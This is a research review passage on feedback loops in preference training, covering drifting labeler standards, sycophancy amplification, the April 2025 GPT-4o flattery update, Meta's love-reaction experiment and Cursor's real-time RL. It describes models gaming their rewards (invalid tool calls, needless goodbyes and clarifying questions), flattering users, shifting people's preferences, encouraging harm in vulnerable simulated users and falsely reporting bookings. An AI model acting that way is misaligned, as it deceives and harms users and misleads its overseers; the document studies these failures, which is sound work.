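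Qiu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, to simulate 100 people. Each of these agents held an opinion on one of four topics from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that had read all the agents' opinions. On every topic, the agents' opinions converged near one extreme of the range. But the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority, and they describe the simulations as simplified.

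Their evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a log of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. The researchers extracted the concepts in people's messages and measured the variety of those about morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. But at all three switches to a newer model version, the trend turned downwards. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety also fell after version switches, though only two of the declines were statistically significant. The decline in the main measure was just short of significance (p = 0.07).

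Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. Under the hypothesis, the new versions changed people because they had learned from people. But the trend could equally have changed at the switch date because a new version was better at certain tasks and so attracted different questions. The variety of people's messages is also weak evidence of how they would judge a given answer. The study makes a feedback loop in beliefs plausible, but doesn't establish that one exists, let alone one in labelers' standards.

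### Discounting old comparisons

If preferences change, a developer could give recent comparisons more weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) does this with non-stationary direct preference optimisation, which multiplies the loss on a comparison made at time t by γ^(T − t − 1) when training takes place at time T. With γ = 0.95, a comparison made 14 steps earlier than another gets about half as much weight. With γ = 1, the method is ordinary direct preference optimisation.

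Son and colleagues proved that the trained policy approaches the best one for current preferences as data accumulate, provided the total drift is limited. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on comparisons with artificial drift over 100 steps. In one experiment, the labels switched from one reward model to another partway through. When the switch came late and flipped most labels, discounting older comparisons predicted the new preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than standard methods. In another experiment, the labels shifted gradually from American opinions on global issues to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones, and discounting raised accuracy from around 55% to over 60%. Discounting did not hurt performance when preferences stayed the same.

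In some experiments, the researchers set γ using the date of the switch, which a developer would not know. A more basic limitation is that they attribute drift to outside causes, such as new information or cultural trends. An outside change makes old comparisons out of date, but if the policy caused the change, they may be the only record of what people wanted before it.

The trait example shows the difference. Suppose an outside event raises labelers' liking for the trait from 1 to 2 after the third round. Alternatively, suppose nothing happens outside, but their liking is 1 plus 0.75 times the level they last saw. After five rounds, training gives these levels:

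| Cause of the change | All rounds weighted equally | Latest round only |
|---|---|---|
| Outside event | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| The policy itself | 1.86 | 3.05 |

After the outside event, people want a level of 2, and training on only the latest round of feedback reaches that level immediately. When the policy itself changes people's preferences, the best level by their original standard is 1. By that standard, a level of 1.86 scores slightly better than having none of the trait (by 0.13), and a level of 3.05 scores much worse (by 1.60). Pooling feedback across rounds only delays the rise, because both methods eventually settle at 4.

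To decide how quickly to discount older preference labels, a developer needs to know what caused the drift as well as how large it is. One way to investigate the cause is to compare long-serving labelers with new recruits who have not read the policy's output. If both groups' judgments differ from the older labels by the same amount, the cause is probably outside the loop. If only the long-serving labelers' judgments differ, discounting the older labels would train the policy on preferences it had shaped.

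### Whose judgment counts

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) formalizes the problem of deciding what an AI should do when people's preferences can change. The standard reinforcement learning framework has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. The paper adds a person's "cognitive state", θ, which includes anything that affects the person's judgments. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

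In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories each day or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a believer. If it does nothing, he has his original outlook the next day. The two versions of Bob score the AI's actions differently:

| | AI shows conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Believing Bob | 100 | −100 |

To add up the rewards, we must decide which version of Bob's preferences to use for each day. Suppose he starts with his original outlook and the AI plans for three days. If we score each day by his preferences at the time, showing him conspiracy theories every day earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing earns 30. By this measure, the AI should convert him, even though he objects at the start.

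Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each of which makes this decision differently:

| Notion | What counts | Best action for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | His judgment on each day | Convert him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | His judgment at the end, applied to every day | Convert him | Ignores all earlier objections |
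| Initial reward | His judgment at the start, applied to every day | Do nothing | Would keep him a believer if he started as one |
| Natural shifts reward | The judgments he would have had without the AI | Do nothing | Gives up on helping people improve their judgment |
| Constrained real-time reward | His judgment on each day, with any influence forbidden | Do nothing | Forbids good influence too |
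| Myopic reward | His judgment today, with no planning ahead | Do nothing | Overlooks delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | The judgment of whichever Bob is "correct" | Depends on the choice | Someone must choose |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Bob must find the result at least as good as inaction | Do nothing | One objection can block everything |

ParetoUD stands for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. It rules out any policy that some version of the person considers worse than inaction. From the remaining policies, it picks one that cannot be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another.

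Planning over a shorter period does not reliably solve the problem. Under real-time reward, converting Bob to conspiracy theories yields more reward only from the third day, so an AI that plans two days ahead would not convert him. But an AI that plans only one day ahead will choose clickbait, which pleases people that day and loses their trust later. Retraining may not help either, because a converted Bob would tell the developer that he wants more conspiracy theories.

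Carroll and colleagues consider standard RLHF closest to final reward, because labelers judge a response after it has affected them. They also list it under myopic reward, since each response is usually trained without regard to later ones. Over many rounds, ordinary retraining resembles myopic reward because it fits the model to labelers' current preferences. The performatively optimal policy in the trait example resembles final reward, since it has changed the labelers who judge it. Son and colleagues place their method between privileged and initial reward. The method treats present preferences as the right ones, so future users get a model fitted to past preferences.

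Giving each person a separate model does not avoid the choice. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalised assistants still target the user's currently inferred preferences. Qiu and colleagues likewise argue that personalisation would turn one large echo chamber into many small ones.

### Two stories with the same numbers

Five of the notions leave Bob alone, which seems right, but Carroll and colleagues are dissatisfied with them because of a second example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She does not want to be nudged while she is tired, but once she has exercised, she is glad of it and wants the nudges to continue. The rewards and transitions are the same as Bob's, so any rule that uses only these must either nudge Diana and convert Bob, or do neither.

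Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight notions they examined either permits questionable influence or is too cautious to be useful. They concede that a fuller description of the two cases could tell them apart, but doubt that anyone could include everything relevant. Their examples show that each notion can fail, but do not prove that every possible rule must. Carroll and colleagues say only that a simple solution may not exist.

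Whether ParetoUD is too cautious also depends on how much the judgments conflict. Bob's two selves want opposite things, so ParetoUD allows only inaction. In the trait example with a reaction strength of 0.25, labelers disagree about how much of the trait they want, but all of them want some. If the level cannot exceed 2, the best level is 1 by the original standard and 1.5 by the most changed one. ParetoUD is a usable rule for moderate drift of this kind, because it would accept any level between those two, including the 1.33 that ordinary retraining reaches, and reject the performative optimum of 2.

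It requires knowing every standard people could come to hold, and what would have happened without the AI. The second is hard to define for a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people already use.

### A reply based on kinds of influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, answer Carroll and colleagues directly. They regard ParetoUD as too conservative, and influence on people's preferences as unavoidable and not bad in itself. A developer should therefore limit the kinds of influence a system may have. They propose five constraints:

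- A person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values should not come into greater conflict.
- The person should endorse what happened when looking back.
- Preferences should not move too far or too fast compared with a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor.
- Factual errors that shape the person's preferences should not increase.
- When the system is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

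Unlike the numbers, the constraint on factual errors distinguishes Bob from Diana, because conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs while exercise gives Diana none. Judging the changes by how Bob and Diana feel afterwards does not distinguish them, since Bob is as content as Diana once he believes the theories. A limit on how far preferences move does not either, because it would treat equal shifts equally.

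That constraint does not cover many of the concerns about preference training, since people can come to expect flattery or longer answers without believing anything false. Kanwal and Tran report no experiments and do not specify the measures, limits or baseline. They also acknowledge that their five constraints involve moral choices that others could make differently.

People may also have preferences about being influenced, regardless of the result. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that pushes a position, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot directly express such a preference, because its reward functions score actions and outcomes but not changes from one reward function to another.

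### Changes that are learning

Training to people's original standard is appealing because the model had no part in forming it, but this assumes that people had a standard worth preserving. Kanwal and Tran cite psychological research in which making a choice changed people's preferences mainly when those preferences were weak or uncertain beforehand. Labelers comparing two explanations of a subject they have never thought about may have no original standard.

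People also learn from what they read. The practitioners in Shankar and colleagues' study added criteria when they met errors they had not imagined, and a developer who discarded those criteria would get a worse product. Kanwal and Tran cite their earlier finding that students' preferences about education rest partly on mistaken theories and change when someone corrects the mistakes. Schools, doctors and therapists change people's preferences deliberately, and most people approve of much of this.

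A developer could look for signs that a new standard came from learning. One sign is that people adopt it once they are given the reasons for it. If labelers now reward careful sourcing because they have seen an unsourced claim turn out to be false, new recruits should come to agree after seeing the same case, without first reading thousands of responses. A preference that develops only after long exposure is more likely to be habit. Another sign is that labelers still hold the standard after a few weeks away from the model.

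Neither sign is decisive, because some good judgment takes long practice, as in music or medicine, and people can keep a bad habit for years. When the two signs conflict, a developer can still train separate reward models on comparisons from new and long-serving labelers, and see which responses both models score highly and which they score differently.

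## Training on feedback from users of deployed products

When a company trains a chatbot on its users' reactions, the users become the labelers. They are unpaid and judge the version currently in use, and an updated model can reach them within days or even hours. They also differ from paid labelers in ways that affect the feedback loop: they judge answers to their own questions, most of them never react, and those who dislike the product can leave.

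If approval rises over several rounds but the model has not become more useful, the likely explanations are that the model has learned to produce responses that earn good feedback without being good, that different people are now giving the feedback, or that the same people have changed their standards. The published cases are mostly examples of the first.

### When training amplifies agreement

The best-studied way for a model to earn undeserved approval is sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user who is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes it more common. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let A be 1 for a response that agrees and 0 for one that corrects the user. Under the formula for the best penalised policy, training changes the share of agreeing responses by

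Cov(A, exp(r / β)) / Z,

where the covariance runs over the responses of the original model, π₀. Agreement therefore spreads if agreeing responses have a higher average value of exp(r / β) than correcting ones. When training is light, this comes down to whether the reward model gives agreement a higher average score.

Suppose the original model agrees with the user 30% of the time:

| Learned rewards | Agreement after training, β = 1 | Agreement after training, β = 0.1 |
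|---|---|---|
| Agreement scores 0.5 more than correction | 41% | 98% |
| Correction scores 0.5 more than agreement | 21% | 0.3% |
| Corrections score 0.5; agreement scores 0.3, but 1.0 in one case out of 20 | 27% | 76% |

In the last row, the reward model gives higher scores on average to responses that correct the user, so light training makes the language model less sycophantic. Heavy training makes it much more sycophantic, because it promotes the few responses that agree with the user and score very high. A company that checked only a lightly trained version would wrongly expect heavy training to reduce sycophancy.

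The size of the effect also depends on how often the original model agrees. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a model is so confident that it never agrees, training has no agreement to amplify. But heavy training can still make rare agreement more common. With the rewards in the first row and β = 0.1, agreement would rise from 0.1% to 13%.

The gap in rewards comes from labelers' choices between an agreeing response and a correcting one. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, the sign of the gap depends on the average log-odds that agreement wins, rather than how often it wins. Suppose agreement beats nine out of ten corrections 60% of the time, but the tenth correction is so clear that it wins 99% of the time. Labelers then choose agreement 54% of the time, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward model gives corrections a higher reward on average. A few very clear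 corrections can therefore outweigh a mild general preference for agreement.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong answer or an unfounded objection to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several ordinary responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the winner more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. This is good evidence that the difference in average score between endorsements and corrections predicts whether such selection increases or reduces sycophancy. It is weaker evidence of the size of the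 problem in a product, where most users do not open with a mistake.

They also calculated the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep training from increasing agreement. The penalty is 0.5 at either value of β in the first row of the table. In the last row, it is zero at β = 1 and 0.2 at β = 0.1. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and the researchers did not train a model with it.

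### How much people favour agreement

Users of a product nearly always judge responses to their own prompts, so they might favour agreement more than paid labelers do. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, since someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that shares it.

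Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured the taste for agreement in three public datasets. A language model graded how far each response validated what the user had said, and whether the user's claim deserved it. The figures below are the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating response, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less validating one:

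| Type of claim | Anthropic's crowdworkers (HH-RLHF) | Chatbot Arena visitors | Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preference is weak overall, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that it was often strongest where the user was right, which is not a labeling error. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where visitors ask their own questions and are not accountable to anyone. They clearly favoured responses that validated bad moral claims. This fits the conjecture but does not test it, because the datasets also differ in the models compared, the topics and the instructions.

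Not all sycophancy comes from preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of open models, from before any fine-tuning to release. Models that had only learned to predict text already shifted their answers towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further if the claim came from a professor. They seldom dropped a correct answer when the user objected, "Are you sure?" Every fine-tuned version dropped correct answers more often, but this increase appeared as soon as developers had trained the models on example conversations, before they used any preferences. Preference training then made the problem worse in one family of models and reduced it in another.

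### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company had decided this was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

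OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a ChatGPT update made the model sycophantic. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also gave the model fresher data and changed how it used memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

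Before the launch, the new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test that gave it to a small share of users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model.

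The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on thumbs-up data produces flattery, which then raises the model's score in the A/B test. A larger test would have made the company more certain of the result without correcting this bias.

This is most likely a case of exploited feedback. The faulty version was fully live for only a few days, so users' standards had little time to change, and users' long-standing preference for agreement is enough to explain the favourable ratings. But the company did not publish the ratings or retrain the model without the new signal. It calls its explanation an early assessment, and says only that user feedback "can sometimes" favour agreeable responses and "likely" amplified the shift. The case is therefore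 weaker evidence against thumbs-up data than its reputation suggests.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI later promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B test results are good, and to try some models on volunteers before launch.

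That last change would help if people come to regret flattery, but not if they keep enjoying it. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, the agreeable chatbot's advantage persisted. Like the performative optimum, a long-term measure could also reward a model for changing what people want.

### Meta's "love" reactions

Meta ran a controlled experiment on a similar signal. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, which they do for about one message in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million past messages to predict these "love" reactions. They chose this signal partly because new users who gave more hearts were more likely to be active in their second week, although people who like a product will tend to do both.

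They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on love. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users:

| Version | Weight on love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
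| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version shows a clear gain, with about 1,280 hearts per million prompts compared with 1,000. The moderate version's gain is less certain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, which is too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although many came from the same user.

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both trained models learned to say goodbye, and they asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version sometimes ended a conversation for no reason, then said "bye" again each time the user replied. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning the model raises its reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure.

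Goodbyes cannot account for much of the 28%, however. If a response with "bye" gets twice the usual number of hearts, two extra such responses in every hundred raise the total by about 2%. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, which the researchers noticed when they read the responses and confirmed with a sentiment classifier. The biggest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. It is harder to say whether cheerfulness is also a hack, because some of these users may have wanted a warmer chatbot. The fall in the helpfulness score is some evidence that it is, but that score came from a reward model trained on the choices of paid annotators, not of the users having the conversations.

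The experiment shows exploited feedback, at least in the goodbyes. Users were assigned to the three versions at random, so a different mix of users at the start was not the cause. A general change in standards was not the cause either, since users of all three versions were reacting over the same period. Han and colleagues trained on the reactions only once, so the experiment cannot show how another round would have affected users.

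### Fifteen generations of Meta's characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer-running loop at another Meta team, which trained 15 generations of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team released eight of these generations between mid-2024 and April 2025, each trained on data that included recent conversations with users. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight increased both the share of people who used the characters and how much those people used them.

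Version 12 was the exception. On prompts from users, the reward model scored its responses higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but on prompts from internal testers it did so in only 43.7%. Use per active user fell by 2.9%, and the model overused emojis. This is ordinary overoptimisation, and the team now treats any win rate above 65% as a warning.

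The team also tried to predict users' reactions, as Han and colleagues had, and concluded that the predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward. Thumbs-up reactions, like hearts, cluster at the end of conversations, where people exchange thanks and compliments. Users also tend to skip the button when the model asks a useful clarifying question and press it once they have their answer, so a model trained on these reactions learns not to ask such questions. Nie and colleagues therefore use comparisons by trained annotators as the main reward and use predicted reactions only to help select example responses. Their work was on a separate product and was mostly done before Han and colleagues published, so it does not show that Meta changed its mind about hearts.

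*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) instead proposes predicting several user behaviours over several time periods, so that a developer can see which one the model is exploiting and penalise it.

The character project also contains some rare evidence on whether standards drifted. The team collected annotators' comparisons in batches and trained a new reward model each time on all the data so far. For comparisons of responses in stored conversations, the accuracies were:

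| Reward model trained on data up to | September 2024 batch | December 2024 batch |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.5% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 74.2% |

The September reward model did little better than chance on comparisons made three months later. Either a change in the annotators' standards or new kinds of response could explain this. The second row makes new kinds of response the more likely explanation. If annotators had reversed their preferences, a single reward model trained on both batches should have become worse at predicting the older comparisons, and it did not. This evidence is limited, because a large reward model might distinguish responses from the two periods and apply a different standard to each. The annotators also followed guidelines that the team deliberately kept stable, whereas users have no such guidelines.

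### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes AI coding software, has a much faster loop. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains its coding agent, Composer, on programmers' responses to it. Each cycle collects billions of tokens of real use, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it against a set of tests and releases it. A cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day. The speed keeps the training data close to what the current model produces, which the team considers important because the signal is noisy.

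In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's code was more likely to stay in the user's project (+2.28%), and users sent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages (−3.13%). The agent also responded 10.3% faster. The company does not give sample sizes or margins of error.

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, gamed its reward in two ways. One was to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer has to call a tool to edit a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so these examples went unpenalized. For example, if success earned 1 point and failure lost 1, attempting a task with a 20% chance of success would score −0.6 on average, while an invalid call would score 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

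In the other case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Clarifying questions are often appropriate, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking and start editing. The share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. The team noticed the drop through its monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make gaming easier to detect. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get something done, so they will object and in effect report each hack as a bug. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model.

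The argument depends on that condition, which did not hold in either of their examples. Users were presumably annoyed by broken tool calls, but the reward did not reflect this because Cursor had discarded those examples. In the second example, the team found the problem by monitoring the editing rate. Users' objections help only if the company records them or someone monitors a metric that reflects them.

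The argument also works better for code than for conversation. A programmer who gets a question instead of an edit knows that the work is not done. ChatGPT users who got flattery apparently liked it, so their feedback didn't identify it as a problem. Programmers can also be misled, as in Wen and colleagues' study, and when they are, faulty code will stay in the project and count as a success.

Both of Cursor's hacks are cases of exploited feedback, and neither requires users to change. But a change in users would be hard to notice in this loop. At one update every five hours, there are about 144 updates in a month. If programmers take weeks to get used to how the agent behaves, every update trains on feedback from people who are still adjusting to many earlier ones. Rank and colleagues' results support waiting until people have adjusted, which conflicts with keeping the data fresh. Cursor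 plans to learn from longer tasks, on which users judge a finished result every few hours. That would slow the feedback, though the company's reason is that such judgments are clearer.

### Treating a vulnerable minority differently

Average ratings can also hide what a model does to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a safety-trained Llama model with eight billion parameters and trained models over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings came from users simulated by another language model, in conversations about personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics.

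When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. In a more realistic test, on personal problems, only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, meaning they would reward a response that encouraged them to harm themselves or others. The model learned to recognise these users from details in their background and encouraged them to do harm, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

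The formula for the best penalised policy shows why being rare does not protect vulnerable users. It sets the probabilities for each prompt separately, using only the rewards for responses to that prompt, so the prompt's rarity has no effect. If anything in the prompt reveals that the user is vulnerable, the best policy responds as it would if every user were vulnerable. In practice, a model needs enough examples to learn to distinguish these users, and in this simulation 2% was enough.

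Such behaviour is hard to detect from outside. If approval among the 2% of users who are vulnerable rose from 50% to 90%, overall approval would rise by only 0.8 percentage points. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in safety data, even as three quarters of the training set, did little to change the behaviour but improved the test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking conversations, however, the model stopped falsely reporting that a booking had gone through but turned to a different deception, talking users out of wanting one.

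Each simulated user rated the model by a fixed rule, so this too is exploited feedback. One setting comes closer to changing the user. Users asked about a risky decision, the model's advice affected what they did, and they gave higher ratings later if the short-term outcome was pleasant. The researchers concede that this setup was unrealistic.

No real users took part in any of these experiments, and nobody knows what share of real users would reward a model for harming them. The results show that ordinary training can lead a model to single out such users if they exist and the model can recognise them. Recognition is easier in products that store information about their users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, even without further training, placing a user profile before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models.

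### When dissatisfied users leave

Paid labelers keep working when they dislike a model, but users can leave, and the developer then loses their feedback. This can look exactly like a change in standards. In the trait example, a person with liking m wants the trait at level m. If 600 users want a level of 1.5 and 400 want 0.5, training aims at the average, 1.1, which is further from what the second group wants than from what the first group wants. If half of the second group's remaining members then leave after each round, the next levels are 1.25 and 1.36, and later ones approach 1.5. A developer would see what looks like a growing taste for the trait, much as in the original example, though no user's taste had changed.

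Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, studied how the departure of badly served users affects a model that also learns from its own output. In one experiment, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model learned to continue American news articles, starting with 3,000 left-leaning and 2,000 right-leaning ones. The researchers treated left-leaning readers as the badly served group and reduced their share of the data each round. They measured the share of the model's continuations that leaned right on a balanced set of articles, which was 55.9% before the loop began.

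| Data used in each round | After three rounds, each continuing from the last model | After three rounds, each restarting from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Real articles | 59.8% | 60.9% |
| The model's own continuations | 71.4% | 64.9% |

When the model was trained on real articles, losing left-leaning readers shifted it by four or five points. The shift was larger when the model was trained on its own text, and largest when each round started from the previous round's model, which matches what Wolf and colleagues found for preference training. Keeping the data from earlier rounds slowed the shift but did not stop it.

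Of these cases, only this one concerns a change in the pool of users, and no users actually left. Wang and colleagues set the departure rate in advance, so their experiment shows the effects of users leaving but not whether they would leave. The models also learned mainly by imitating text, without ratings or comparisons.

Users who leave can distort a company's measurements as well as its training data. In Meta's character project, one of the two main measures was the average amount of use among people who used the characters at all. If a new version drove away casual users, that average would rise even if nobody used the product more. The other measure, the share of all assigned users who were active, would fall. This is a good reason to report both, as Nie and colleagues do.

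To find out whether ratings changed because users left or because users' standards changed, a company can check whether users who were present throughout still rate the same responses as they did before. Correcting the training data for departures is harder. The company can give extra weight to remaining users who resemble those who left, but these users were probably less dissatisfied with the model, since they stayed.

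## Feedback loops within a single task

In an in-context feedback loop, feedback on a model's output enters its prompt and changes its next output while the weights stay fixed. For example, when someone asks a chatbot to rewrite an email five times, each complaint changes the next draft, even if the company never trains on the conversation. The feedback can come from a person, a second language model acting as judge, or a program such as a set of software tests.

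| | Iterated preference training | In-context feedback loop |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model's weights | The text in the prompt |
| Time per cycle | About five hours at Cursor, a week in Anthropic's 2022 project | Usually seconds or minutes |
| What ends it | The developer stops collecting feedback or updating the model | The user is satisfied, the tests pass, or the time or number of rounds runs out |
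| Who gets the result | Everyone who uses the new model | Whoever set the task |

Saved prompts fall between feedback within a single task and training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) explains that when a system revises its instructions to raise a score and then reuses them, the changes affect every later task, but anyone can read the instructions and restore an old version. In one production system the paper describes, a prompt edit raised the share of explanations passing a judge model's check from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at identifying defects did not improve.

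### Choosing the best-scoring draft

The simplest way to use a score within a task is to write several drafts and keep the one that scores highest. Suppose each draft's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

The higher of two such scores averages 0.80. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that average. The chosen draft therefore has an average quality of 0.40, and its score is too high by the same amount on average. With 16 drafts, the highest score averages 2.50, so quality and overstatement average 1.25 each. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's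 value.

The exaggeration grows with the number of drafts, but the quality of the chosen draft can grow too. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove that choosing from more drafts can reduce quality only if the drafts with the very highest scores are worse, on average, than drafts that score a little lower. Independent errors that follow a bell curve never meet this condition. If huge errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, an extreme score is weak evidence of quality, and the quality of the chosen draft eventually returns to the average as the number of drafts grows. If the errors vary most among bad drafts, the chosen draft can end up worse than one picked at random.

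A rare trick has the same effect. Suppose one draft in 100 contains something that always earns a score of 10, far above any ordinary draft, but has a quality of −2:

| Drafts to choose from | Average quality without the trick | Chance that the chosen draft uses the trick | Average quality with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 2% | 0.35 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 15% | 0.77 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 47% | −0.08 |
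| 256 | 2.00 | 92% | −1.69 |

A test of the score on typical drafts would probably miss this, because 99% of drafts are unaffected.

Such failures seem to be uncommon when the judge is a good reward model. Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of several hundred mathematics problems and had four reward models choose among them. When the reward models were given the question, choosing from more answers never led to a statistically clear drop in accuracy. The clearest failure came when one of them scored answers without being given the question. Its accuracy peaked with 4 answers to choose from and was 6 percentage points lower with 256. In a wider collection of tasks, failures were rare and all involved writing code.

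Selection is also weaker optimisation than training. Choosing the best of n drafts moves a model's output by at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, according to a formula that Wahi cites, which is 1.8 nats for 16 drafts. Wolf and colleagues trained policies that moved as far as 200 nats. The formula's limit applies only when the drafts are independent. In a revision loop, each draft is based on the previous one and feedback on it, so small changes can add up.

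### The essay-editing experiment

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, gave an early demonstration that revision can raise a score without raising quality. They began with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. A language model acting as judge gave each essay scores from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, following a rubric on grammar, depth, detail and style. A second copy of the same model, the author, then rewrote the essay. Each essay went through five revisions. GPT-3.5 filled both roles in one set of runs, and GPT-4 filled both in the other.

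To check the judge's ratings, the researchers had 23 people with a background in the humanities rate the essays using the same rubric. Three people rated each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same run. The researchers also shuffled the versions, so a gradual change in the raters' standards is unlikely to explain any trend across revisions.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. After revision, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's levelled off. Pan and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking, in which the evaluator's score rises while quality as judged by people stagnates or declines. Grammar was the only part of the rubric on which both the judge's and the humans' scores kept rising.

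In one published run, the judge raised an essay's score for detail from 5 to 9 after small changes to the text. The author had reworded some sentences and later added two at the end about what the experience had taught the student. When the author then returned the essay practically unchanged, the same judge lowered the score to 7.

Another copy of GPT-3.5 rated the essays one at a time, without the history of feedback and revisions, and its scores stayed close to the human scores. The original judge therefore inflated its scores because it took part in the loop, not because it was a language model.

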